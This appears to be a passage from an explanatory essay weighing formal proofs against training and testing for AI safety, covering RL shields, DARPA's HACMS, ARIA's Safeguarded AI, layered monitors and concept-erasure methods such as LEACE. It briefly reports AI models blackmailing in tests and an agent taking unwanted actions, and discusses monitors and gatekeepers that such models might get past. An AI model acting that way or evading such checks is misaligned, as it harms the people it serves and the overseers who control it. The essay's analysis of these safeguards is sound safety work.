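Perfect optimization wouldn't rule out bad answers either. In the exact solution above, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive number, so every answer that was possible before is still possible. A very low score can make a bad answer so rare that no user ever sees it, but the reward model has to score it that low even on prompts unlike any it was trained on. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of choices by people whose preferences weren't in their training data. That is good given how often people disagree, but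 far from a worst-case guarantee.

Testing the finished model can put an upper bound on its likely failure rate, but only for inputs like those tested. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their tests for blackmail and similar acts, but they call this "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

### Verified software and the work it can't do

Hatfield-Dodds, a co-author of *Constitutional AI*, would gladly use verified software wherever it outperforms machine learning. But learned systems do better at some tasks, which Hatfield-Dodds calls the residual. If people keep using unverified systems for those tasks, they need another way to make the systems safe, and a plan to build verified tools instead of general AI doesn't include one.

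How much this matters depends on how much work proofs can't cover. Omohundro's design keeps machine learning but requires a proof with every answer, which works only for tasks with a clear specification. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet these conditions.

In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 data, about 57% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. Programming, where specifications are easier to write, probably makes up a larger share now. Still, it's hard to see what anyone would prove about open-ended writing, such as a list of ideas for a birthday party.

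Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed systems can stay competitive. One reason is that developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, but could check each one with little effort once they have a good specification and a scalable verifier. This is plausible for a power grid, where the specification changes slowly, but nobody has a specification for open-ended conversation.

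### When a tool becomes an agent

Some advocates of proof would limit powerful AI to tools that answer questions and don't pursue goals of their own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because, as soon as such a tool exists, someone will ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. A short program can run the commands, report what happened and ask again. According to Hatfield-Dodds, this "trivial for-loop" is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

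Omohundro doesn't deny that the conversion is easy, and would rely on formal checks built into machines such as DNA synthesizers, which apply whether an order comes from a person, a tool or an agent. This is a good answer for equipment that has such checks, but it doesn't help when someone connects the loop to equipment without them, or to an email account. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may be capable of harm, in which case regulating large data centers wouldn't be enough.

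The loop is also a problem for trained behavior. Kutasov and colleagues largely blame Claude 4's misbehavior in tests of AI agents on safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats.

### Why developers rely on judgment and layers

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, explain why Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and a capable model can use judgment, as an experienced professional does. They also think that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. An Anthropic spokesperson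 said in a statement published by Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

Askell and colleagues admit that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. They think rules make the most sense when errors would be very harmful, and they list a few things that Claude should never do. Advocates of proof would agree about such errors, but training Claude to follow an absolute rule doesn't prove that it always will.

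OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argues that explicit rules can't capture all human values, because many depend on context and culture and there is no single moral norm. OpenAI therefore combines training with testing, monitoring and security, so that a serious failure has to get past every layer. It also releases systems gradually and uses what it learns to make later ones safer. OpenAI is still open to proof, and suggests that future AI may make formal verification practical on a large scale.

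Layered safeguards can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. If two such safeguards each miss one dangerous case in a thousand, both will miss only one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation under the same assumption. But a model and its monitor may have similar blind spots, especially if they were trained on similar data, and then the combined failure rate could be much closer to one in a thousand.

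OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example of this approach in practice. A model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use, and the company's existing tests hadn't caught the problem. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. The company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that testing needs to be combined with limited, monitored release. That seems right, but the method depends on early failures being small enough to recover from.

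### The reply from advocates of proof

Dalrymple and colleagues also want several layers of defense and see a place for testing. They object to releasing a highly dangerous system when nobody has measured the risk well enough to justify high confidence, even though a safer system would be less competitive.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has made this case in public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development without stopping it, with independent safety evaluators working inside AI companies. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell responded that a new aircraft can enter service only after it passes all its tests and receives a government certificate, even if that takes more than a year. He has also drawn a comparison with nuclear power, where society accepts a one-in-a-million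 annual risk of a meltdown, according to a column in The New World. Russell wants AI developers to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a similarly strict limit.

This is a strong answer to anyone who uses competition as an excuse. But Hatfield-Dodds is mainly predicting what people will build, while Russell is arguing about what governments should allow. Russell's rule would keep unverified systems off the market only if governments enforced it on every serious competitor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution isn't enough unless developers worldwide adopt it.

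Russell's examples also support a measured limit on risk more than formal proof, since aircraft certification relies partly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves allow a safety case to rest on empirical evidence, theory or both. A developer who trains and tests could in principle meet Russell's demand, although it would be hard to show a risk as low as one in a million with ordinary testing. The developer would also need to know what to measure. In a Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that AI companies must prove their systems safe, but conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

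## The case for proving a few narrow properties

Safety is hard to define for most of what a chatbot does, but some failures are easy to define, such as a tank overflowing or a login without a valid key. The middle position is to prove properties that rule out such failures and leave the rest to training and testing. Developers keep the learned system's flexibility and put a small component with proven properties between it and the place where a failure would do serious harm.

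### How a shield works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that modifies or rejects the program's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. If the program chooses from a list of actions, the shield can hide the unsafe ones. If the action is a number, such as how far to open a valve, the shield can replace an unsafe value with a safe one nearby.

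Suppose a tank holds 10 liters and now has 8. In each step, either 0 or 1 liter flows out, and a learned controller decides how much to add. The controller proposes adding 3. The outflow isn't known in advance, and if it's 0, the tank would overflow, so the shield allows at most 2. If 1 liter does flow out, adding 3 would have been safe, and the shield has blocked a liter unnecessarily.

More generally, if the tank has L liters, the controller adds a, and o flows out, the next level is L + a − o. The rule has to hold even when o is 0, so the shield requires a ≤ 10 − L. If the level is at most 10 now, this limit guarantees that it will be at most 10 after the next step, and so after every later step. Adding nothing is always allowed, so there is always a safe action.

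The main attraction of the middle position is that the operator can retrain or replace the controller without a new proof, because the proof, as with the self-driving car, doesn't depend on how the controller makes its choices.

Many shields have to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the valve is slow, so whatever the controller adds now, it also adds in the next step. Adding 2 could then take the tank to 10 liters and then 12, so the shield can allow only 1. Software can find such limits from a safety rule and a model of the environment. One method starts with all the states that obey the rule and removes any state from which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until no such state remains. In every remaining state, at least one action keeps the system safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that does not.

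### A shield in a grid world

A shield restricts what a system can do, which could hurt performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in two small simulated worlds made of tiles. In one, the agent could slip into lava. The shielding software generated a model of the world and calculated the risk of breaking the safety rule for every combination of state and action. During training, the shield hid actions that were too risky.

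The researchers trained agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and one agent without a shield. Both shields kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training. In the other world, the researchers set the threshold to 0 and designed the shield for an adversary's worst-case behavior. They report that this freed the agent to learn its task instead of learning by trial and error what to avoid.

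The shield helped here, probably because a good agent has little reason to walk beside lava. In the tank, the safest action and the most useful one were different, and the shield reduced performance. A few violations still happened in this study, so a threshold above zero limits risk without eliminating it. A grid world is also about the easiest case, because software can generate a model of it.

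### When nobody has a good model

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shielding methods typically require a known model of how the environment behaves, which is seldom available in practice. Its method uses samples to estimate a range for each probability in that model, and requires safety under the worst values in those ranges.

In the tank example, suppose the data show only that the outflow is 0 in 2% to 6% of steps. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of overflow, the shield still has to stop the controller from adding 3. If more data narrow the range to 3% to 4%, the shield can allow it. For a given set of ranges, the shield provably permits every safe policy and no unsafe one, so it's no more restrictive than necessary. But the true probabilities lie within the ranges only with high confidence, so the guarantee for the real environment is partly statistical.

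Other methods use even less knowledge and prove less. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) guarantees safety from the start of training if it has an exact model of the environment. Without a model, the shield has to learn to estimate danger, and the proof shows only that the method converges. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) similarly depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, so in both cases the safeguard relies on the same kind of learning it was supposed to check.

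### Attackers stuck in a helicopter's camera

Proofs are labor-intensive, which is another reason to keep the proved component small. Verifying the seL4 kernel's roughly 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. But a small kernel can protect a lot of unverified software if it keeps programs from interfering with each other.

The best-known demonstration is HACMS, a program the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers started with a hobbyist quadcopter whose software was so interconnected that anyone who broke into one part could control all of it. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines using formal methods and divided the code on its mission computer into partitions. A team of professional hackers then failed to break in.

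The researchers next tested Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned version of a military helicopter. The hackers quickly took over the whole system, including the flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it. The researchers then secured the helicopter in the same way as the quadcopter and gave the hackers six weeks to try again. They failed, even after the researchers gave them access to the partition that ran the camera. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

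The failed attacks seriously tested the assumptions behind the proofs, though they don't prove that the helicopter was secure. HACMS also shows that a guarantee can have little effect on performance when it restricts only what an attacker can do. But "small" is relative, since the researchers rewrote four-fifths of the quadcopter's code. The protection was also narrow. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers couldn't reach the flight controls but might still disrupt camera functions over unprotected Wi-Fi.

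### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started with a much bigger goal and has since moved toward this kind of narrow proof. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The program's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed using powerful AI to build "gatekeepers" that would let other AI systems act only within proved limits.

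AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and people would audit both. Other AI models would look for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set limit under every plausible starting condition. A formally verified checker would have to accept the proof before anyone deployed the system. One sample specification allows an AI controller at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

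ARIA planned to fund tools for writing models and proofs, machine-learning teams to train AI for this process, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple's larger hope was that if the demonstrations convinced scientists around the world, governments and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple thought such an agreement could be stable if the work took less than 15 years and, along the way, produced more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

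In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon do much of what the team was supposed to develop. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would fund none of the applicants.

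Dalrymple's "leading hypothesis" for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. It would protect the connections within power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Dalrymple expected AI to change society sooner than the original plan had assumed, and information technology projects produce results faster than physical infrastructure ones.

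ARIA then canceled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The original plan had depended on the possibility that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and ARIA says that AI progress has falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so if attackers can get a capable model that has no gatekeeper, defenders have to strengthen whatever the attackers might target.

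Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modeling and proof. She also says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Physical systems remain a later goal.

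ARIA's decision weakens the case for waiting until everyone agrees to prove systems safe. The original plan needed nearly every serious developer to cooperate, while a verified firewall is useful to a water company even if no one else installs one. The decision doesn't show that gatekeepers can't work, because ARIA's reasons were about timing, politics and the spread of AI, not a failed experiment.

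### Choosing what to prove

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, explains where a proved component is worth having. The component should sit at a choke point, such as a gateway that all traffic has to cross, or protect many other systems. Its developers must also be able to state a meaningful security property and list what the proof assumes. ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million.

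ARIA argues in the call that software is especially suited to this approach because a remote attacker can only send bits. If engineers can specify everything a program is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA limits this argument to "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. It cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave the other 60–70%.

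One target ARIA suggests is proving that everything an AI system produces, including text and commands to other software, passes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect outside the system. ARIA calls this claim "structural" rather than "semantic", meaning the proof wouldn't show that the checks recognize harmful output. The AI model can stay as flexible as before, but the proof wouldn't improve a safety filter that misses half of all dangerous answers.

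Another suggested target is a runtime that limits which tools, files and websites an AI agent can use. Engineers would assume that an attacker might take over the agent, and prove only that the agent can't exceed the permissions it already has. This is much like the helicopter's camera partition.

### Harms that cross boundaries

The most serious objection to the middle position is that separate proofs may not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Suppose one tank drains into a second, which also has a capacity of 10 liters and currently contains 8. The second tank's shield doesn't count the water from the first, so it lets the second tank's controller add 2 liters. If another liter arrives from the first tank and nothing flows out, the second tank overflows. Both shields' proofs are still correct, but the second assumes that no other water comes in.

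Many real harms have this form. Aviation Today reports that Little Bird's camera can calculate the coordinates of a place on the ground, and the helicopter then uses them to fly around it. A proof that the camera's software can't alter the flight controls doesn't show that those coordinates are right. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens drones protected only by HACMS-style isolation or only by runtime monitoring. An AI agent with permission to read customer files and send email could leak the files without exceeding either permission.

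Engineers can solve the tank problem by making each component's assumptions part of the proof. They prove that the first tank never releases more than 1 liter per step. The second tank's shield assumes this limit and lets its controller add only 1 liter, because 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The two proofs together establish that neither tank overflows, so nobody has to analyze the two controllers jointly. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to support this kind of reasoning, and hopes to move from verified components to properties of whole systems.

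Proofs about boundaries also help, because they can remain true no matter what happens inside a component. The hackers could do anything they liked in the camera partition and still couldn't get out. But both replies depend on someone knowing how the parts affect each other. That is realistic for two tanks and a pipe, but much harder for an AI agent that works with people, because an email can affect almost anything its reader does.

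Ammann acknowledges in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system is still hard. ARIA's call therefore includes an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the developers spend the last week reviewing the results. The attackers may find a connection that the developers missed, but they can't show that there are no others.

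## Does the proved property cover the harm? Evidence from concept erasure

A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other programs can use to make decisions. A recruiting site, for example, might guess people's professions from the vectors of their biographies. The site may not want gender to affect the guesses, but a simple program can often read gender from the same vectors. Concept erasure, which edits the vectors to remove such information, can come with a proof. Researchers can then measure the specification gap directly by testing how well other programs still recover gender from the edited vectors.

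### What linear guardedness requires

A linear predictor multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Under linear guardedness, no such predictor beats the best constant guess. *LEACE* proves this for the average of any convex loss, one whose graph never curves downward, such as squared error.

The main theorem is that vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. For gender, the average of the women's vectors has to equal the average of the men's.

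One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's mean vector. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every class, so always making it does at least as well as using the linear predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess by adding a small linear term in the direction in which they differ.

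Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between the vector and the label. Let z_j be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, and let p_j be the share of people in that class. For each coordinate x_i of the vector,

Cov(x_i, z_j) = p_j × (mean of x_i in class j − mean of x_i overall)

Since p_j isn't zero, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal. We can therefore check a claim about infinitely many predictors by comparing a few averages, which are easy to compute.

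### The smallest edit that works

Replacing every vector with zeros would satisfy the guarantee, but the result would be as useless as the classifier that always answers "seven". LEACE considers all edits that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. Among those that satisfy the guarantee, it picks the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance. The answer has an exact formula:

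r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original vector and μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it stretches and squeezes them until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. P is a projection that keeps only the part of the whitened vector lying along directions that correlate with the label. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. (If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a generalized inverse takes the place of W⁻¹.)

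A small example shows why whitening helps. Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, let e be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the vector be (z + e, e). Its covariance with z is (1, 0), so only the first coordinate correlates with the label. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, e), and the mean squared change is the average of (z + e)², which is 2.

But the first coordinate also contains e, which is unrelated to the label and is still present in the second coordinate. LEACE restores e to the first coordinate and returns (e, e). The vector has changed only by z in the first coordinate, so the mean squared change is 1.

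In the original vector, z moves the point along (1, 0) and e moves it along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. After whitening, z moves the point along (2, −1)/√5 and e moves it along (1, 2)/√5, which are perpendicular. Removing the part due to z therefore leaves the part due to e unchanged, and undoing the whitening gives (e, e).

### Equal averages can hide different groups

Now let the vector be a single number x, which is +1 or −1 equally often in one class and +3 or −3 equally often in the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value of x is always 1 in the first class and 3 in the second, so it reveals the class every time. A neural network can compute an absolute value with two simple units, so the rest of a language model, which is itself a neural network, could recover the class.

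Even a linear score can cause harm here. If a company accepts everyone whose x is above 2, it accepts half of the second class and nobody from the first. The average scores are equal, as the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't cover decisions made by applying a cutoff to them. If the classes are equally common, guessing "second class" whenever x is above 2 and "first class" otherwise is right 75% of the time, while a constant guess is right 50% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

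*LEACE* also warns that when a classifier has several classes, a second classifier that reads its probabilities can sometimes recover the erased attribute, because turning scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step.

### The 2023 results

The researchers tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model from Google, using a dataset of short biographies with labels for gender and profession. After the edit, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

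They also measured the true-positive gap, which is how much more often the classifier correctly recognizes a profession for one gender than for the other. The combined gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 78.1%.

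The proof held throughout. The true-positive gap compares women and men in the same profession, while linear guardedness only makes their average representations equal across all professions combined. Their averages can still differ within one profession, such as among surgeons, and refitting probably let the classifier use those differences.

LEACE outperformed an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. In an experiment with 18 part-of-speech categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and met the guarantee. The proof helped preserve expressive power here because the researchers knew exactly how much they had to remove.

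### Why LEACE stays linear

The researchers chose linear predictors partly because the problem then has an exact solution. They also cite interpretability research suggesting that networks often store features along linear directions, in which case removing those directions may be enough. Earlier nonlinear erasers used kernels, functions that measure how similar two vectors are. An eraser built with one kernel often failed against predictors that used another.

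One of their experiments supports the second reason. They removed linearly readable information about parts of speech from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, and its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. The model evidently relied heavily on linearly stored information, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a model could use nonlinear traces when only those remain. The researchers wonder whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

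They also conjecture that protecting an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without badly damaging the vectors is computationally intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. Erasing an attribute is probably at least as hard as finding it, and in the worst case the vectors could contain it in encrypted form.

The example with 1 and 3 illustrates the exception for known data. Anyone who knows how x is generated can keep its sign and discard its size. The sign is positive half the time in both classes, so it can't be used to predict the class, and discarding the size removes only the information about the class. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model's vectors are generated.

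### Matching whole distributions

An obvious way to strengthen the specification is to require the classes to have the same distribution, not just the same mean. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD, which trains a projection to reduce a distance between the classes' distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information.

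Training only brings the distributions close together and doesn't explicitly make the means equal, so Saillenfest and Lemberger offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first. The linear guarantee still holds after the second step, while the evidence that the method works against nonlinear predictors comes from tests. Projection is also imprecise for some data. In the example with 1 and 3, the only projection that makes the two distributions equal deletes x.

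Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a series of small neural networks instead. Each one makes the vectors less statistically dependent on the attribute and is trained to keep other information. After each step, they measure how well nonlinear classifiers can predict both the attribute and the task, to see how much task performance is lost as the attribute is erased. Their method brought prediction of the attribute close to chance on every dataset they tried, which none of the earlier methods they tested did.

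The amount of useful information lost in erasure varied a lot between language models. With vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, Akbari and colleagues removed gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. The loss was much larger with BERT's vectors. They conclude that the loss may reflect how a particular model mixes gender and profession information, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world. Erasure also removed more useful information when the data used for it were skewed, for example when 80% of the happy messages and only 20% of the sad ones came from the same dialect group.

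The most direct challenge to the conjecture comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into an erased one. A decoder then receives the erased vector and the attribute's true value, and tries to rebuild the original. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the erased vector and the attribute

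where λ sets how much the second term counts. If the decoder can rebuild the original perfectly, the encoder has removed nothing except the attribute. If the erased vector is independent of the attribute, no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing. In the example with 1 and 3, the encoder would keep the sign of x, and the decoder, knowing the class, would multiply it by 1 or 3.

Simai and colleagues prove that these two conditions together are enough to achieve complete nonlinear erasure while preserving as much other information as possible. After their method was applied to BERT's vectors of the biographies, gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance, and profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. The test setups differ, but 74% is only a few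 points below the profession accuracy LEACE kept when it removed only the linearly readable gender information.

This doesn't refute the conjecture. The theorem describes vectors that already meet both conditions, and Simai and colleagues say training isn't guaranteed to produce such vectors. No one can confirm exact independence from a finite sample, either. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the attribute, but profession isn't independent of gender. When that assumption fails, it's impossible to erase the attribute perfectly and also preserve everything worth keeping, although in a simulation small departures from independence did only a little damage.

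Still, the results make nonlinear erasure look much more practical than it did in 2023. A developer can now choose between a proof that covers only weak predictors and good test results against strong ones. If people with ordinary machine-learning tools will receive the vectors, the test results seem more relevant to the harm, because they can train a nonlinear classifier as easily as a linear one.

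### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

Erasing an attribute can also remove information about the task when the two are correlated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's requirement that the covariance between the vector and the attribute be zero, and also requires that the covariance between the vector and the task label stay the same. The paper proves that exactly one projection meets both requirements with the least distortion. On the biographies and on toxic text detection, SPLINCE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier erasers when the task and the attribute were strongly correlated.

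*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit to this advantage. For an attribute with two classes, LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same direction, so both leave a linear classifier with the same information. If the classifier is retrained to its optimum without a penalty on large weights, it makes the same predictions after either edit. The difference between the two methods therefore matters mainly when the classifier isn't retrained.

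They also prove that both methods have a deeper problem. When the task and the attribute are correlated, vectors that are linearly guarded both across the whole population and within each task group must lose all linear information about the task.

The main example is a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube, because that is part of their treatment history. In the dataset, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one.

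Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images that show a collapsed lung and 0 for those that don't, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. The simplest way to make them equal is to lower the score by 0.77 for every image with a tube. But then, among patients with the same diagnosis, a low score suggests a tube, which it didn't before. The edit also makes a treated collapsed lung harder to detect, since its average score is now only 0.23.

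He and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). They also tested their own variant, TC-LEACE, which makes the means equal within each diagnosis but allows them to differ overall.

| Vectors | Linear detection of collapsed lung | Linear prediction of a tube, given the diagnosis | Best prediction of a tube, given the diagnosis |
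|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.771 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.624 | 0.767 |

The last column includes nonlinear predictors. TC-LEACE protected patients about as well as LEACE did and recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, so most of LEACE's accuracy loss did not improve privacy among patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can already guess that a tube is fairly likely, and the hospital can't prevent this while sharing useful vectors. The avoidable harm is what the vectors reveal beyond the diagnosis, which LEACE's guarantee does not address. When the task and the attribute were only weakly correlated, TC-LEACE had little or no advantage.

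Neither edit hindered nonlinear predictors much. He and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and vectors from four image models. Linear predictors trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear predictors averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, because the guarantee holds only for the fitting data. Nonlinear predictors averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, even among photographs with the same task label.

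An auditor who ran only the first test would report perfect erasure, although nonlinear predictors could still recover most of the attribute. The theorem is correct and the edit has the proved property, so this discrepancy comes from the specification.

A badly chosen edit can even increase the leak. He and colleagues tested another method, proposed for medical images, that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear predictor could detect tubes more easily from the edited vectors than from the unedited ones.

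### When two concepts share a direction

LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes a concept, but that edit can still destroy something useful. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show this in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so features have to share directions. They set two features, A and B, to point in opposite directions along the same line. When they used LEACE to remove B, the network's error on A more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.044.

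No linear edit can avoid this when the two features lie on exactly the same line. If they are only close, a linear edit can remove one and keep the other, but it has to stretch some vectors. Samanta and colleagues prove that the stretch is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example with (z + e, e), the directions are 45 degrees apart and the bound is about 1.4. If ρ is 0.99, the bound is about 7, and any error along the stretched direction grows by the same factor.

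One way around this is to rearrange the vectors first. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation that separates the unwanted attribute from the task, then apply existing erasers, including LEACE. This raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, with about the same leakage. Together with the DeepSeek result, this suggests that much of the performance lost to erasure depends on how a model stores information, which developers can change.

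### Training a model to ignore an attribute

Developers could instead fine-tune the model to stop using the attribute. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model storing gender along a straight line, and it can directly target the behavior people care about, such as treating women and men in the same profession alike. *LEACE* itself suggests improving methods that change a model's training if erasing linear information from every layer proves unsatisfactory in practice.

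But training often leaves the attribute in place. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods on fine-tuned versions of BERT. With the best of these methods, a nonlinear classifier could still predict the attribute 12 to 14 percentage points better than chance.

The small network in *Hidden, Not Deleted* helps explain how this happens. The researchers trained it to stop reporting feature B while keeping the part that produces the internal vectors fixed. The output for B fell to chance (AUROC 0.504), and the error on A didn't change. On both measures, training looked at least as good as LEACE. But B was still present in the network, and reversing a small part of the training brought its AUROC back to 0.82.

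When the researchers let training change the internal vectors too, the same reversal no longer worked, and a linear predictor's AUROC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of B. Training can therefore weaken the stored information, but a developer who looks only at the output can't tell whether this has happened.

Ordinary training on new tasks can also make features look erased when they are still recoverable. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image models that learned one task after another and seemed to forget features they had used earlier. The features had mostly shifted to new positions, and a linear map between the old and new vectors recovered a large share of them.

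This evidence doesn't prove that fine-tuning is worse at preventing the harm. A model's vectors may encode an attribute that its output doesn't depend on, and most of these tests measure whether a predictor can recover the attribute from the vectors, not how the model treats people. For privacy, though, the harm is that others can recover the attribute, so keeping it out of the model's own output doesn't help.

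### Removing objects from image generators

Image generators allow a more direct test because people can look for the unwanted object in the pictures. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) remove objects such as golf balls and chain saws from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their method edits the matrices that process the words of a prompt. Like LEACE, it has an exact formula and needs no training.

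The first step finds a harmless substitute for the unwanted concept. The second changes the matrix so that the unwanted concept produces the substitute's output, without affecting a chosen list of other concepts. If W₀ is the original matrix, D is the change and c is the vector of a concept on the list, then Dc = 0, so (W₀ + D)c = W₀c and the edited layer gives exactly the same output for c as before.

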